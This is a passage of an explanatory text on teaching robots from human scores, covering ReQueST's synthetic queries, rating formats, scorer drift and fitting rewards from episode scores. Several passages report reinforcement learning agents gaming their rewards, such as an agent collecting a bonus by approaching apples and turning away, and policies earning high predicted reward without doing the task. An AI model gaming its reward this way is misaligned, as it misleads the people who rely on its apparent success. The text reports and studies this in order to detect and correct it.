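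The second part is the reward model. The scorer labels each step of a clip as good, neutral or unsafe, and an ensemble of four neural networks learns to predict the labels. Each label $c$ has a fixed reward $R_c$, and the predicted reward is the average of these, weighted by the ensemble's mean probabilities $\bar p$:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \sum_{c} \bar p(c\mid s,a,s')\,R_c$$

In the navigation test below, a good step was worth 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step with an 80% chance of being neutral, a 10% chance of being good and a 10% chance of being unsafe therefore has a predicted reward of $0.1 - 1 = -0.9$.

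#### Four reasons to ask

ReQueST generates a separate clip for each of four objectives. The first is uncertainty. With $m$ networks in the ensemble, their disagreement about step $t$ is

$$u_t=\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_1\,\|\,\bar p)+\dots+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)}{m}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one network's probabilities $p_i$ are from the ensemble's average, and is zero when they are identical. The objective $J_u(\tau)$ is the average of $u_t$ over the steps in the clip. Suppose an ensemble has two networks, and one gives a step a 90% chance of being unsafe and a 10% chance of being neutral, while the other gives the reverse. The average is 50–50, and the disagreement is about 0.37. If both networks give 50–50, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero. The rule therefore favours steps on which the networks' predictions differ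 over steps on which every network gives similar probabilities to the different labels.

The second and third objectives look for the highest and the lowest predicted reward:

$$J_+(\tau)=\sum_{(s,a,s')\in\tau}\hat r(s,a,s'), \qquad J_-(\tau)=-J_+(\tau)$$

Scoring the clips with the highest predicted rewards exposes reward hacking before a robot learns it. If the scorer labels such a clip neutral or unsafe, the prediction was too high for behaviour that training would have encouraged. Clips with the lowest predictions provide examples of danger, which ordinary episodes may not contain.

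The fourth objective, $J_n(\tau)$, is novelty, the average distance between the new clip and the clips that already have labels. To compare two clips, the program pairs every state $s$ in one with every state $s'$ in the other and averages this quantity over the pairs:

$$q(s,s')=-\exp\big(-\lVert f(s)-f(s')\rVert\big)$$

The function $f$ is an encoder like the one in Deep TAMER. Two identical states give −1, and two very different states give almost 0. Novelty is most useful early on, when the ensemble has been trained on too few labels for its disagreement to be very informative.

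#### Keeping the clips realistic

An unrestricted search for a high objective can produce clips that make no sense to a person. ReQueST therefore adds the log-probability of the trajectory under the dynamics model:

$$\tau_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_{\tau}\;\big[J(\tau)+\lambda\log p_\phi(\tau)\big]$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets how much realism counts. Suppose the dynamics model predicts that the wheeled robot will move 10 cm in one step, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 2 cm. A clip in which it moves 50 cm is 20 standard deviations from the mean, which lowers the log-probability by $20^2/2 = 200$. At $\lambda = 0.001$, this lowers the clip's score by 0.2, and the search might still choose the clip if it is useful. At $\lambda = 1$, it lowers the score by 200, and the search will almost certainly reject the clip.

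The search adjusts a clip's states and actions in small steps to raise the total. The scorer then labels the four resulting clips, the program refits the reward model, and the cycle repeats. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the scorer stop when the clips with the highest and lowest predictions look right and the uncertain ones are hard for a person to judge too.

#### The navigation test

The test map is a square with a goal towards the lower left and a trap towards the upper right. In training, the agent starts in the lower left corner, near the goal. In the test, it starts in the opposite corner and has to get round the trap.

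Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two ways of collecting real episodes in the training environment. One used the policy that maximised the current predicted reward, and the other used random actions. All three methods began with a few labelled demonstrations.

The real episodes rarely came near the trap, and the reward models trained on them identified none of the unsafe states. The demonstrations contained neutral states near the starting corner and good states inside the goal, further up and to the right, so the models wrongly predicted that states even further in that direction were also good. In the test, the agents never reached the goal and ended up in the trap about 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

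ReQueST made the same bad extrapolation at first. Its earliest clips with high predicted reward were in the upper right corner, where the scorer labelled them neutral. Later ones clustered inside the goal. Clips with low predicted reward clustered inside the trap, and those with uncertain predictions clustered along the edges of the goal and the trap.

The highest-reward clips were not essential, however. When Reddy and colleagues removed one objective at a time, only removing the uncertainty clips hurt the navigation results. Without the highest-reward clips, the others must still have been able to correct the bad extrapolation.

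The result is dramatic partly because of how Reddy and colleagues set up the test. They placed the two starting corners so that training would miss the trap, ran each method with only three random seeds, and used a scoring program that always gave the right label. They also wrote the dynamics model by hand and set $\lambda$ to 0. Each query was a single step from the starting corner to any point on the map, much further than the agent could really move, so a query could in effect request a label for any location.

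The navigation test is therefore good evidence for asking about places the robot has not visited, but it hardly tests the learned dynamics model or the realism term. Even asking about random points on the map worked, although it took more queries.

When Reddy and colleagues tested the agents from the training corner instead, ReQueST did no better than real episodes. This fits Hu and colleagues' argument for recent behaviour, since a robot that will work where it trained mostly needs good predictions there. A simple precaution for the wheeled robot is to start some training episodes in other parts of the room. This takes almost no extra work in a simulator, and it lets a person score real approaches to the pillar from every side.

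#### Car Racing

The second test was a top-down video game in which a car drives round a track. A step was good if the car reached a new stretch of road, neutral if it had already been there, and unsafe if it left the road. Here the system did have to learn the dynamics model, using images. Each query was a clip of 50 steps.

ReQueST again beat both ways of collecting real episodes, although this time the training and test environments were the same. The real episodes lacked variety and rarely showed the car off the road. Removing the lowest-reward clips hurt performance the most, which makes sense if the reward model lacked examples of danger.

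Realistic clips worked best in Car Racing. Reddy and colleagues got their best results with $\lambda = \infty$, where the dynamics model calculates every next state and the search can change only the actions. Even high finite values of $\lambda$ had produced incomprehensible clips, so the researchers also started each clip from a real game image. Car Racing tests the complete method better than the navigation map does, though both experiments used a simulated scorer and three seeds.

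### ReQueST with human scorers

Random actions are a poor way to train a dynamics model on a real robot because some will make it hit things. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) used careful human driving instead. Their agent had to collect three apples in a simulated 3D arena, one of them behind a gate, without falling off the edge.

Twenty contractors first spent eight hours each exploring the arena while trying to stay away from the edge. A neural network was trained on recordings of these sessions to predict the video that would follow any sequence of actions. A contractor then scored generated clips by drawing a curve under each one with the mouse, from −1 near the edge to 1 very close to an apple. The first 500 clips came from random actions. The next 200 were selected using the reward model, half for high predicted reward and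 half for low.

The scoring took 10 hours and the exploration 160, so about 94% of the human work went into the dynamics model. That effort may be worthwhile if many tasks can share the model. For a single robot with a decent simulator, it would be a lot of work to find good queries.

The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent with the true reward ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times while learning. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all caused by contractors' mistakes during exploration.

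Random clips were a poor source of rare events. Only about 10 of the first 500 showed the agent eating an apple. When the contractors used only the labels good, neutral and unsafe, the agent ate barely one apple per episode. The curves worked better, probably because the reward model could learn even from clips in which the agent only approached an apple.

It is unclear how much the 200 selected clips helped. Every version of ReQueST in the comparison used them, and performance levelled off after about 250 scored clips of both kinds.

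The generated video was also unreliable. Apples flickered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes turned into a jumble of colours, so the contractors had less information to judge by and the predicted rewards fluctuated. Separately, Rahtz and colleagues added a hand-written bonus for when the predicted reward rose and then suddenly dropped, which was supposed to mean that the agent had eaten an apple. But the agent sometimes got this bonus by walking up to an apple and turning away.

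Rahtz and colleagues point out that the method depends partly on nearly unsafe states, which let careful people record what approaching danger looks like. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor offers no such state to record, because the cup is safe until the gripper opens. The wheeled robot is easier because a person can drive it slowly towards the pillar and stop before hitting it.

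### Asking about apparent successes on a real robot

The highest-reward rule also works without synthetic clips. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) used it on a real robot arm that learned from camera images. The arm had to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box, and put a book into a gap on a shelf.

For each task, a person first supplied 80 images of a finished job. A neural network learned to predict the probability $p(y=1\mid s)$ that an image $s$ showed success, and the logarithm of this probability was the reward. At fixed intervals the program picked the image with the highest prediction since the last query,

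$$s_{\text{query}}=\arg\max_{s_t\ \text{since last query}} \log p(y=1\mid s_t)$$

and asked the person whether it showed a success. (Daniel and colleagues had earlier asked for numerical scores in a grasping study.)

Singh and colleagues asked for labels on the images with high predicted success, because training pushes the arm towards whatever gets a high prediction. If a prediction of 95% is wrong, the arm will learn to repeat the mistake, whereas a wrong prediction of 50% has much less effect on what it learns. They also tried a maximum-entropy rule, which picks the images whose predictions are closest to 50% because those are the most uncertain, but it did not work well.

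They tested the queries alone and together with VICE, an earlier method that trains the network to tell the 80 success images apart from images of everything the robot does.

| Method | Mug | Cloth | Book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success images only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VICE | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Queries | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE and queries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| *Number of queries* | *25* | *50* | *75* |
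| *Training time* | *About 90 minutes* | *About 4 hours* | *About 3 hours* |

Each success rate comes from 10 trials, so the difference between 60% and 100% is less certain than it looks. The overall pattern is still impressive for so few answers, since Christiano and colleagues needed around a thousand comparisons even for simulated tasks that did not use images.

The queries may have helped by confirming real successes, which differs from the way Singh and colleagues first describe. VICE already treats everything the robot does as a failure, so the combined method, which worked best, discards "no" answers and adds only the "yes" answers to its examples of success. It relies on VICE to deal with false successes.

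The person had to answer a question every two and a half to five minutes, which is easy work but leaves little time for anything else. A single image also doesn't show how the robot reached its final position. The person would answer "yes" to a picture of the wheeled robot at its dock even if the robot had scraped the pillar on the way, so this kind of query suits tasks in which only the result matters.

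### When to ask

Singh and colleagues spread their requests for ratings evenly over training, while Kharyal and colleagues made many early and fewer later. A new reward model starts with random predictions, so early ratings stop the robot from practising arbitrary behaviour. Longer gaps later give the robot time to adapt to each new version of the reward model, so the scorer sees new behaviour in the next batch.

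But an untrained robot rarely does anything worth scoring. Lee and colleagues note that its behaviour is neither varied nor coherent, so scoring it teaches the robot little. PEBBLE first lets the robot practise without a scorer, rewarding it for reaching a wide range of states. For the wheeled robot, it seems sensible to wait until it can at least drive around the room, and then score it often.

Kharyal and colleagues also changed which episodes they used. They drew on the 50 most recent, taking a third of their queries from the 30% with the highest predicted returns and the rest from the other 70%. An episode in the top group was therefore only about 17% more likely to appear than one in the other group. Their choice of clip within each episode favoured good behaviour more strongly, because half the time they took the stretch with the highest predicted return, and otherwise they took a random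 one.

Kharyal and colleagues tested the method without these changes in three simulated tasks, and in two of them it did about as well. Either change alone was enough to maintain performance, and using both brought small but consistent gains. When they added the early-heavy schedule to four other methods, the results stayed about the same or got worse.

However, a person should keep scoring as the robot trains. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training, rather than all at the start, improved the results and stopped the agent from exploiting errors in the reward model. A robot that exploits such an error behaves in ways that nobody saw in the first batch, so only later comparisons can reveal the error.

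None of these experiments tested whether an early-heavy schedule suits human scorers. Kharyal and colleagues tested their schedule with simulated ratings, and the eight people in their user study rated a fixed set of recordings. Unlike a simulated scorer, a person may well become more careless after scoring a hundred clumsy first attempts.

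## Designing the score and collecting it

The simplest way to score an episode is with a pair of buttons for success and failure, and the most detailed is with a curve that rates the robot's behaviour throughout the video. A more detailed score can give the reward model more information, but it also gives the scorer more chances to be inconsistent.

| Format | Example for the wheeled robot | What it can express | What it leaves out |
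|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 1 for docking without touching anything, otherwise 0 | Whether the result is acceptable | How close a failure came, and which successes were better |
| A few ordered grades | "Very bad", "bad", "good" or "very good" | Rough quality, including that every crossing so far is bad | Differences within a grade, and how far apart the grades are |
| A number from 0 to 10, or a slider | 7 for a safe but slow crossing | Small differences | Which part of the crossing earned the number |
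| A curve along the video | A line that rises as the robot rounds the pillar and nears the dock | When things went well or badly | Qualities that no single moment shows, such as a steady speed |

### Two buttons, a few grades or a number

A success-or-failure label is enough when only the result matters, as in Singh and colleagues' mug and cloth tasks, but it works less well early in training. If the wheeled robot fails its first 50 crossings, they all get the same score, and the reward model can't learn from them that stopping just short of the dock is better than driving into the pillar.

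Ordered grades can record that difference. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train a reward model from such grades. They point out that someone comparing two bad crossings can pick the better one but cannot say that both are bad. A comparison also carries at most one bit of information, while a choice among five grades can carry up to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits if the scorer uses all five equally often and makes no mistakes.

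More grades do not always help. White and colleagues tested different numbers of grades with a simulated scorer. On a simulated walking robot, more grades gave better results, and five or six worked better than comparisons. On a four-legged robot, two or three grades worked better than comparisons, but adding more made the results worse. They suspect the cause was the boundaries between the grades, which they had spaced evenly over the whole range of possible rewards. With even spacing, most of a clumsy robot's early clips may end up in the bottom grade or two. Another possible cause is how the program fits the reward model, because when Kharyal and colleagues varied the number of grades, their own method, R4, stayed stable while White and colleagues' method got worse.

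Another problem with scores from 0 to 10 is that the step from 3 to 5 may mean less to the scorer than the step from 5 to 7. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi repeat an older finding that people's numerical scores are usually not optimal as rewards. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, measured how repeatable such scores are. They recruited 90 online workers to watch 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the workers clicked "good" or "bad" after each clip, and the other half chose a number from 0 to 10. The researchers didn't tell the workers that the last 100 clips were identical to the first 100.

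Workers with two buttons gave the same answer both times for 76.3% of the clips. Those who gave numbers from 0 to 10 repeated the exact number for 25.2%, came within one point for 58.2%, and came within two points for 77.7%. Random answers would match half the time with two buttons and fall within two points about 40% of the time with numbers, so the numbers were roughly as repeatable as the two-button answers. Neither was very repeatable, even though Yu and colleagues chose the task because it is easy to understand. Both groups took about half an hour.

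The workers' standards also drifted. Between the two halves, the average score moved by more than 5% of the scale for 41 of the 45 workers who gave numbers and 33 of the 45 who used buttons, more often upwards than downwards. The change was statistically significant for 27 workers who gave numbers and 15 who used buttons. Unlike in COACH's dog experiment, earlier good or bad behaviour can't explain the drift, because everybody saw the same clips in both halves, so standards can evidently move even when the robot does not improve.

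Yu and colleagues then trained a separate TAMER agent on each worker's answers and ran it ten times on the real robot. When they subtracted 5 from each number, so that low numbers counted as punishment, the agents did slightly worse than those trained on "good" and "bad". Their alternative, STEADY, estimates where each worker draws the line between good and bad. It splits the worker's first 20 numbers at their average into a high group and a low group. Each later number goes into whichever group leaves the two further apart, and numbers far from the other group get more weight. A 6 from someone who rarely goes below 5 can therefore count as criticism. With this correction for each worker's habits, agents trained on the numbers earned 4.22 points more than those trained on "good" and "bad", on a scale from −50 to 14.

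### Reward sketching

The curves that Rahtz and colleagues' contractors drew under their clips follow a method called reward sketching, which *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) introduced for real robots. The scorer moves a cursor along the video and draws a line between 0 and 1 to show the robot's progress. The interface displays the frame under the cursor, and the scorer uses a green band at the top only for frames in which the robot has finished the task. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute, so a 200-frame episode takes about a minute or less.

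That takes longer than giving one number, but the curve also shows when the robot did well. If the wheeled robot takes a good line round the pillar and then stops short of the dock, a 5 out of 10 doesn't show which part was good. A curve would rise during the turn and then go flat.

Cabi and colleagues found that people agreed well on which moments of an episode were better, but often disagreed on how high the line they drew should be. Their reward model therefore learns mainly from how frames within one episode rank against each other. If the line is more than 0.2 higher at one frame than at another, the model should predict a reward at least 0.1 higher there. It also learns which frames count as success.

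The robot was an arm with a gripper over a basket. Cabi and colleagues had stored more than 400 hours of video of the arm controlled by remote human operators, scripts and earlier policies, much of it recorded for other tasks. For a new task, people sketched rewards for a limited number of episodes, and the reward model then labelled the remaining recordings. A policy learned from the labelled recordings without moving the arm. The arm learned to lift and stack objects of varying shapes, to lift a cloth, and to insert a USB key even when somebody moved the computer. In some cases it did better than the human operators, who failed in about 15% of their demonstrations.

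These impressive results come from using the sketches together with the demonstrations and a very large store of recordings, so they don't show how much the sketches contributed on their own. The first reward models were also often wrong, and policies learned behaviour that earned a high predicted reward without doing the task. A person then had to sketch some of those episodes to correct the model, which usually took two or three rounds per task.

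Sketching suits tasks in which a person can compare two moments and say which is closer to the goal. Cabi and colleagues say it would be hard to use where speed matters or the movement repeats, as in walking. This makes it awkward for teaching the wheeled robot to drive. Neither slowing down near people nor leaving more room at the pillar is progress towards the dock, so the scorer would have to decide how far the line should drop for each.

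### What people put into a score

People use rewards for more than judging what the robot has just done. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people train Sophie, a virtual robot learning to bake a cake. Players dragged the mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and 1, and could click on an object first to attach the reward to it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback.

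Even so, 15 of the 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf in front of Sophie. Sophie had not yet achieved anything with it, so the players were presumably indicating what to pick up next, but the learning program treated the reward as praise for the current situation.

Players also gave more praise than punishment, with 69.8% of their rewards positive on average. Most already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some told Thomaz and colleagues that they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement. Punishment may also have seemed pointless because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

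The trainers changed their behaviour as they worked out how Sophie learned. Many stopped attaching rewards to objects once they noticed it made no difference. The trainers also gave increasingly more rewards per action, at least for the first three quarters of training, apparently because they could see the rewards were working. COACH's use of advantages would explain a decline, the opposite of this pattern.

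Episode scoring should remove some of these problems, since a person watching a recording cannot guide the robot's next action, but encouragement is harder to remove. White and colleagues even mention as an advantage that a person can give high ratings to clips with rare states to make the robot explore. But the reward model is trained on such a rating as if it were a judgement of quality, so the robot may keep repeating behaviour that the scorer only wanted to see more of for a while.

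People who agree on the goal may still disagree about partial credit. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. The robot had to find three cards that were all alike or all different in each of four features, and each board had only one solution. A wrong choice could include one or two of the right cards, or satisfy the rule for some of the features. Nine people's scores depended only on the number of right cards, seven people's only on the number of features that satisfied the rule, and the other 20 people's on both.

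Georgiou and colleagues fitted a simple formula to each person's scores and used it to train a simulated learner. All the scoring strategies were consistent and seemed reasonable, but the learners' accuracy on new boards ranged from 3.2% to 100%. People who knew more about machine learning did not have significantly better strategies. People scoring the wheeled robot could differ in a similar way. After two failed crossings, one person might give more credit for getting near the dock and another for staying clear of the pillar.

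### Eight people grading simulated robots

Many studies avoid such complications by using a program as the scorer. *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues) says researchers often do this because user studies are costly and complex. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of comparison-based methods from 2012 to 2024 that found fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on people other than their authors.

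Kharyal and colleagues' own study of R4 had eight participants. Seven graded clips of a simulated arm reaching for a target, and six graded clips of a one-legged hopping robot. They rated 159 arm clips and 115 hopping clips, and the researchers trained each person's reward models on 100 clips per task, drawn at random from these. Participants could use as few as two grades, but they chose to use between 4 and 12. Some used a grade for only one clip, which gives the reward model very little data about that grade.

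Participants often gave different grades to clips with similar returns under the benchmark's own reward. Some of this was probably inconsistency, but some may have come from the instructions, which asked people to prefer slow, controlled arm movements that the benchmark may weight differently. Robots trained on the human ratings did only slightly worse than robots trained on simulated ratings, so the differences did little harm.

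The participants reported an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is encouraging but weak evidence that the workload is low. Kharyal and colleagues added the workload survey after the first three people had finished, so at most five people answered it. Seven of the eight participants also had a background in computing or AI. Nobody in the study made comparisons, so the results can't show whether grading is easier than comparing.

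### Showing earlier scores

Showing scorers episodes they have already scored can remind them what a given score, such as a 6, looked like. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, built an interface for scoring whole episodes from 0 to 10. Next to each new episode, it displays four earlier ones with their scores. Two have the predicted returns closest to the new episode's, and the other two show the robot taking the most similar paths through space. The scorer can revise the earlier scores or skip the new episode.

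People used about 300 scores to train a simulated arm to press a button reliably. Liu and colleagues give the number of people as two in one sentence and four in another. The experiment shows that people can train a robot this way. It doesn't show that the references made their scores steadier, because the group was very small either way and nobody used the interface without the references.

Liu and colleagues added random errors with a variance of 0.4 or 0.8 to a simulated scorer's numbers. Their method still learned, but performed somewhat worse. Even at the higher variance, two scores for the same episode would fall within two points of each other about 90% of the time. Yu and colleagues' workers agreed that closely 77.7% of the time, although they were judging very short clips, so real scorers may be noisier than the simulated one.

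References could also make a mistake last longer. If the first scorer gives a close pass of the pillar an 8, that 8 will appear beside later close passes and may pull their scores up. Being able to revise old scores is therefore important, and scorers should probably be encouraged to do so as the robot improves.

### Scores or comparisons

References make scoring more like comparing, so an alternative is to ask for comparisons directly. Each comparison requires watching two episodes, so someone who watches 100 crossings can make 50 separate comparisons or give 100 scores. If the scores are spread evenly over five grades, they put 4,000 pairs of crossings in order. These pairs are worth less than 4,000 separate comparisons, because one careless score affects every pair that includes that crossing, but they cover the whole set of crossings.

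*Interactive Robot Task Learning*, by Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, provides the best evidence for comparisons. Thirty people taught Pepper, a humanoid robot, to swing a ball on a string into a cup. One group rated every attempt from one to five stars, while the other watched two attempts and chose the better one.

| | Stars | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts until the first hit, human feedback | 36 | 19 |
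| Share of attempts that hit, human feedback | 18% | 30% |
| Attempts until the first hit, camera feedback | 24 | 28 |
| Share of attempts that hit, camera feedback | 25% | 19% |

The table counts single attempts, so comparisons taught the robot faster even though each one required two attempts. The two groups used different learning algorithms, which could have explained the result. To check this, Hindemith and colleagues replaced the people with cameras that measured how far the ball was from the cup. The advantage of comparisons disappeared, and the algorithm for stars had the higher share of hits. The problem therefore seems to have been the stars people gave.

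Interviews suggest why. Several people gave near misses five stars until the robot's first hit, then gave five stars only to hits. (The paper counts ten of the 15 people doing this in one place and six in another.) The algorithm used every rating as given, so the same near miss could count as excellent early on and mediocre later. Two people also said they had given extra stars to motivate the robot.

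The timing of the robot's changes may also have mattered. With comparisons, the robot changed its movement after every answer, but with stars it changed only after ten attempts, and nobody had told the participants this. One of them had tried to make the robot change by rating it strictly and was disappointed when nothing happened. The delay could not have affected the cameras in this way. The study is therefore good evidence against using raw stars in this way, but weaker evidence against scores that a program adjusts for drift or uses only for their order.

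White and colleagues got better results for scores. People in their user study found rating less demanding, discouraging and frustrating than comparing, and ratings could also lead to better robot behaviour. Hindemith and colleagues found no significant difference in workload, and their two groups spent a similar time teaching (about six and a half minutes with stars and seven with comparisons). Neither format seems clearly easier for people in general.

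Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, combined the two formats. The person watches two episodes, $\tau_A$ and $\tau_B$, and moves a slider towards the better one, further if it is much better. Their model of an error-free scorer puts the slider at

$$\psi = \frac{G(\tau_A) - G(\tau_B)}{\alpha\,\delta}$$

and stops it at −1 or 1 if the result is beyond the end of the scale. Here $\delta$ is the largest possible difference in return between two episodes, and $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how large a difference moves the slider all the way. Suppose $\delta$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If one crossing is worth 2 more than another, the slider goes to $2/5 = 0.4$. A plain comparison would show only that the difference is positive.

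In two studies, 18 and 14 participants taught a robot how they would like it to serve a drink. After ten answers, reward models trained with the slider predicted a person's further answers better than models trained with plain choices. However, when participants watched the behaviour that each model scored highest, they did not like the slider model's behaviour significantly more. They also found the slider slightly harder to use and no more expressive. Wilde and colleagues suggest that a more complex task might be needed to show a difference in the final behaviour.

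For the wheeled robot, grades are a sensible default because the scorer only has to watch one crossing at a time and can give them all low grades if they are all bad. Comparisons are more useful late in training, when most crossings deserve the top grade but the scorer still prefers some to others.

### Collecting the scores

A written description of each grade gives the scorer something fixed to return to. Kharyal and colleagues told their participants that the worst hopping robots fell over immediately, that better ones briefly tried to stand or managed one hop, and that the best hopped several times without falling. Descriptions for the wheeled robot might look like this:

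| Grade | What the scorer sees |
|---|---|
| 0 | The robot hits the pillar or a wall |
| 1 | It hits nothing but never reaches the dock |
| 2 | It docks after passing uncomfortably close to the pillar |
| 3 | It docks and leaves enough room, but the route is jerky or needlessly long |
| 4 | It docks and leaves enough room, by a smooth and sensible route |

Choosing the order of the grades is part of defining the task. On this scale, a robot that never moves gets a higher grade than one that brushes the pillar and then docks. The wording "within 10 cm of the pillar" would produce more consistent scores than "uncomfortably close", but a program could measure 10 cm without a person. Providing a few example clips for each grade may be a better way to get consistent scores with the vaguer wording.

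Repeating episodes shows whether the scorer's standards have drifted. The program mixes some old episodes in with the new ones and hides their earlier scores, so it has to switch off any references for them. Scorers may well not notice the repeats. When Yu and colleagues showed clips to three robot experts, none realised that every clip had appeared twice.

About 20 repeats are just enough to detect a fairly large drift of one point on the scale from 0 to 10. Yu and colleagues' figures roughly imply that the difference between two scores for the same clip has a standard deviation of 2 points, so the average difference over 20 repeats has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{20} \approx 0.45$ points. At ten seconds each, the repeats take a little over three minutes of a half-hour session. If the scores have drifted, the designer can ask for new scores for some old episodes, or train the reward model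 only on the order of scores from the same session. Recording when each score was given also helps, since Metz and colleagues point out that feedback can depend on how tired the person is and how much they know at the time.

A skip button keeps guesses out of the data. Liu and colleagues provided one, as did Kharyal and colleagues. The program should store a skip separately from a middle grade, because "I can't tell" and "average" mean different things. Skipping is a problem when the program selects episodes by uncertainty, since the crossings on which the reward models' predictions differ may be the hardest for people to judge. If the scorer skips many of them, a longer clip or another camera angle might help. Kharyal and colleagues allowed up to 200 steps in their hopping clips because 50 were too few to judge by.

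Several scorers make it possible to tell one person's habits from a shared view of the task, but the program should not simply average their raw numbers. In Yu and colleagues' study, a typical worker who gave numbers differed significantly from 84% of the others in the group, compared with 58% for workers who used two buttons. A practical solution is to have everyone score the same 20 or so episodes before they score different ones. If they rank these episodes in the same order but use different parts of the scale, the program can rescale each person's scores. If they rank them in different orders, they probably disagree about what the robot should do and should discuss it before anyone scores more episodes.

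## Fitting the reward model and extending it to unscored behaviour

An episode score covers a whole crossing, but the robot needs a reward at every step while it practises. The usual approach is to assume that the score is the sum of the step rewards and fit step rewards whose sums match the scores.

### From episode scores to step rewards

The program describes each step by a list of numbers called features, written $x(s,a)$. For the wheeled robot, one feature could be 1 if the robot moved freely on that step, another 1 if it reached the dock, and a third 1 if it hit something. The simplest reward model gives each feature a weight, so that $\hat r(s,a) = w \cdot x(s,a)$. The predicted score of episode $i$ then depends only on its features summed over all its steps:

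$$z_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} x(s_t,a_t), \qquad \hat h_i = w \cdot z_i$$

Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_i \big(h_i - w\cdot z_i\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ penalises large weights, which stops the program from explaining small accidents in the scores with extreme rewards. If the matrix $Z$ has one row $z_i$ for each scored episode and $h$ lists the scores, the solution is

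$$\hat w = (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top h$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Regression can assign credit only when the features vary separately. If the robot slows down every time it turns, no number of scores will show which of the two the scorer liked.

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, proved that a robot can learn a good policy from whole-episode scores alone. They use this same formula, with one feature for each combination of state and action that counts how often the episode visited it. Their guarantee limits the regret, which is the total return the robot loses over $K$ scored episodes compared with the best policy. For a robot with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $H$ steps per episode that also has to learn what its actions do, the regret grows no faster than

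$$S^2 A^{3/2} H^{3/2} \sqrt{K}$$

leaving out constants and logarithms, and assuming that $SA$ is at least $H$. Because of the square root, four times as many scores halve the bound on the average loss per episode.

The conditions are strict. The numbers of states and actions must be finite, each step's reward must lie between 0 and 1, and the score must be the sum of these rewards, apart from random noise. A scorer breaks the last condition if their standards drift, or if they give the same 0 for one collision as for two. The robot must also explore deliberately. To make it do so, Efroni and colleagues add a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and add random noise to the estimated rewards, with more noise where the scores provide less information.

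The bound is also very loose. On a map with 100 positions, four actions and 20 steps per episode, it falls below the worst possible loss only after more than 100 billion episodes. The paper's tightest bound, for a robot that already knows what its actions do and has unlimited computing power, still requires 160,000 episodes. Such bounds are usually pessimistic, but this one is too loose to show whether half an hour of scoring is enough. This is partly because each of the 400 combinations of position and action has its own reward, so a score for one part of the map gives no information about another. A practical reward model needs features that different places share.

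### Different rewards that fit the same scores

Even perfectly consistent scores may not determine the step rewards. Suppose episode A has five free steps and then reaches the goal, and the scorer gives it 1. Episode B has three free steps and then a collision, and the scorer gives it 0. These scores give two equations for three unknown rewards, so infinitely many sets of rewards fit them exactly. The table shows three of these sets and the total reward each would give for twenty aimless steps.

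| Free step | Goal | Collision | Episode A | Episode B | Twenty aimless steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | −0.6 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.43 | 1 | 0 | 2.9 |

With the rewards in the second row, the robot would learn to wander about, since twenty aimless steps earn four times as much as reaching the goal. The third row is the ridge solution for a very small $\lambda$. The penalty on large weights makes this solution unique, but the solution is still bad. One large weight is penalised more than several moderate ones, so the free steps get some of the credit for reaching the goal.

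One more score fixes this. If the scorer gives 0 to twenty steps of wandering, a free step must be worth 0, and only the first row still fits. But those rewards make a collision no worse than wandering, because the scale gave both the same score. Scoring more episodes in the same way would not help. If the collision in episode B had scored −1, the three rewards would be 0, 1 and −1.

The zero point of the scale matters too. On the five-grade scale for the wheeled robot, hitting something gets 0, never reaching the dock gets 1 and a perfect crossing gets 4. If wandering for 20 steps scores 1, each free step is worth 0.05, and a robot that wanders for 100 steps collects 5, more than the 4 for a perfect crossing. Subtracting 1 from every grade before fitting removes this incentive. The problem is easy to overlook because the scorer's order of preference is the same with or without the subtraction.

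### Losses for ordered grades

Ridge regression also treats the steps between grades as equal, so that going from "bad" to "neutral" counts as much as going from "neutral" to "good". White and colleagues avoid this by predicting which grade a clip will get. They first rescale the predicted returns of all the rated clips so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Each grade $i$ then covers a range between two boundaries, $B_i$ and $B_{i+1}$, and a clip with rescaled return $\tilde G$ gets that grade with probability

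$$Q_i = \frac{e^{-k(\tilde G - B_i)(\tilde G - B_{i+1})}}{\sum_j e^{-k(\tilde G - B_j)(\tilde G - B_{j+1})}}$$

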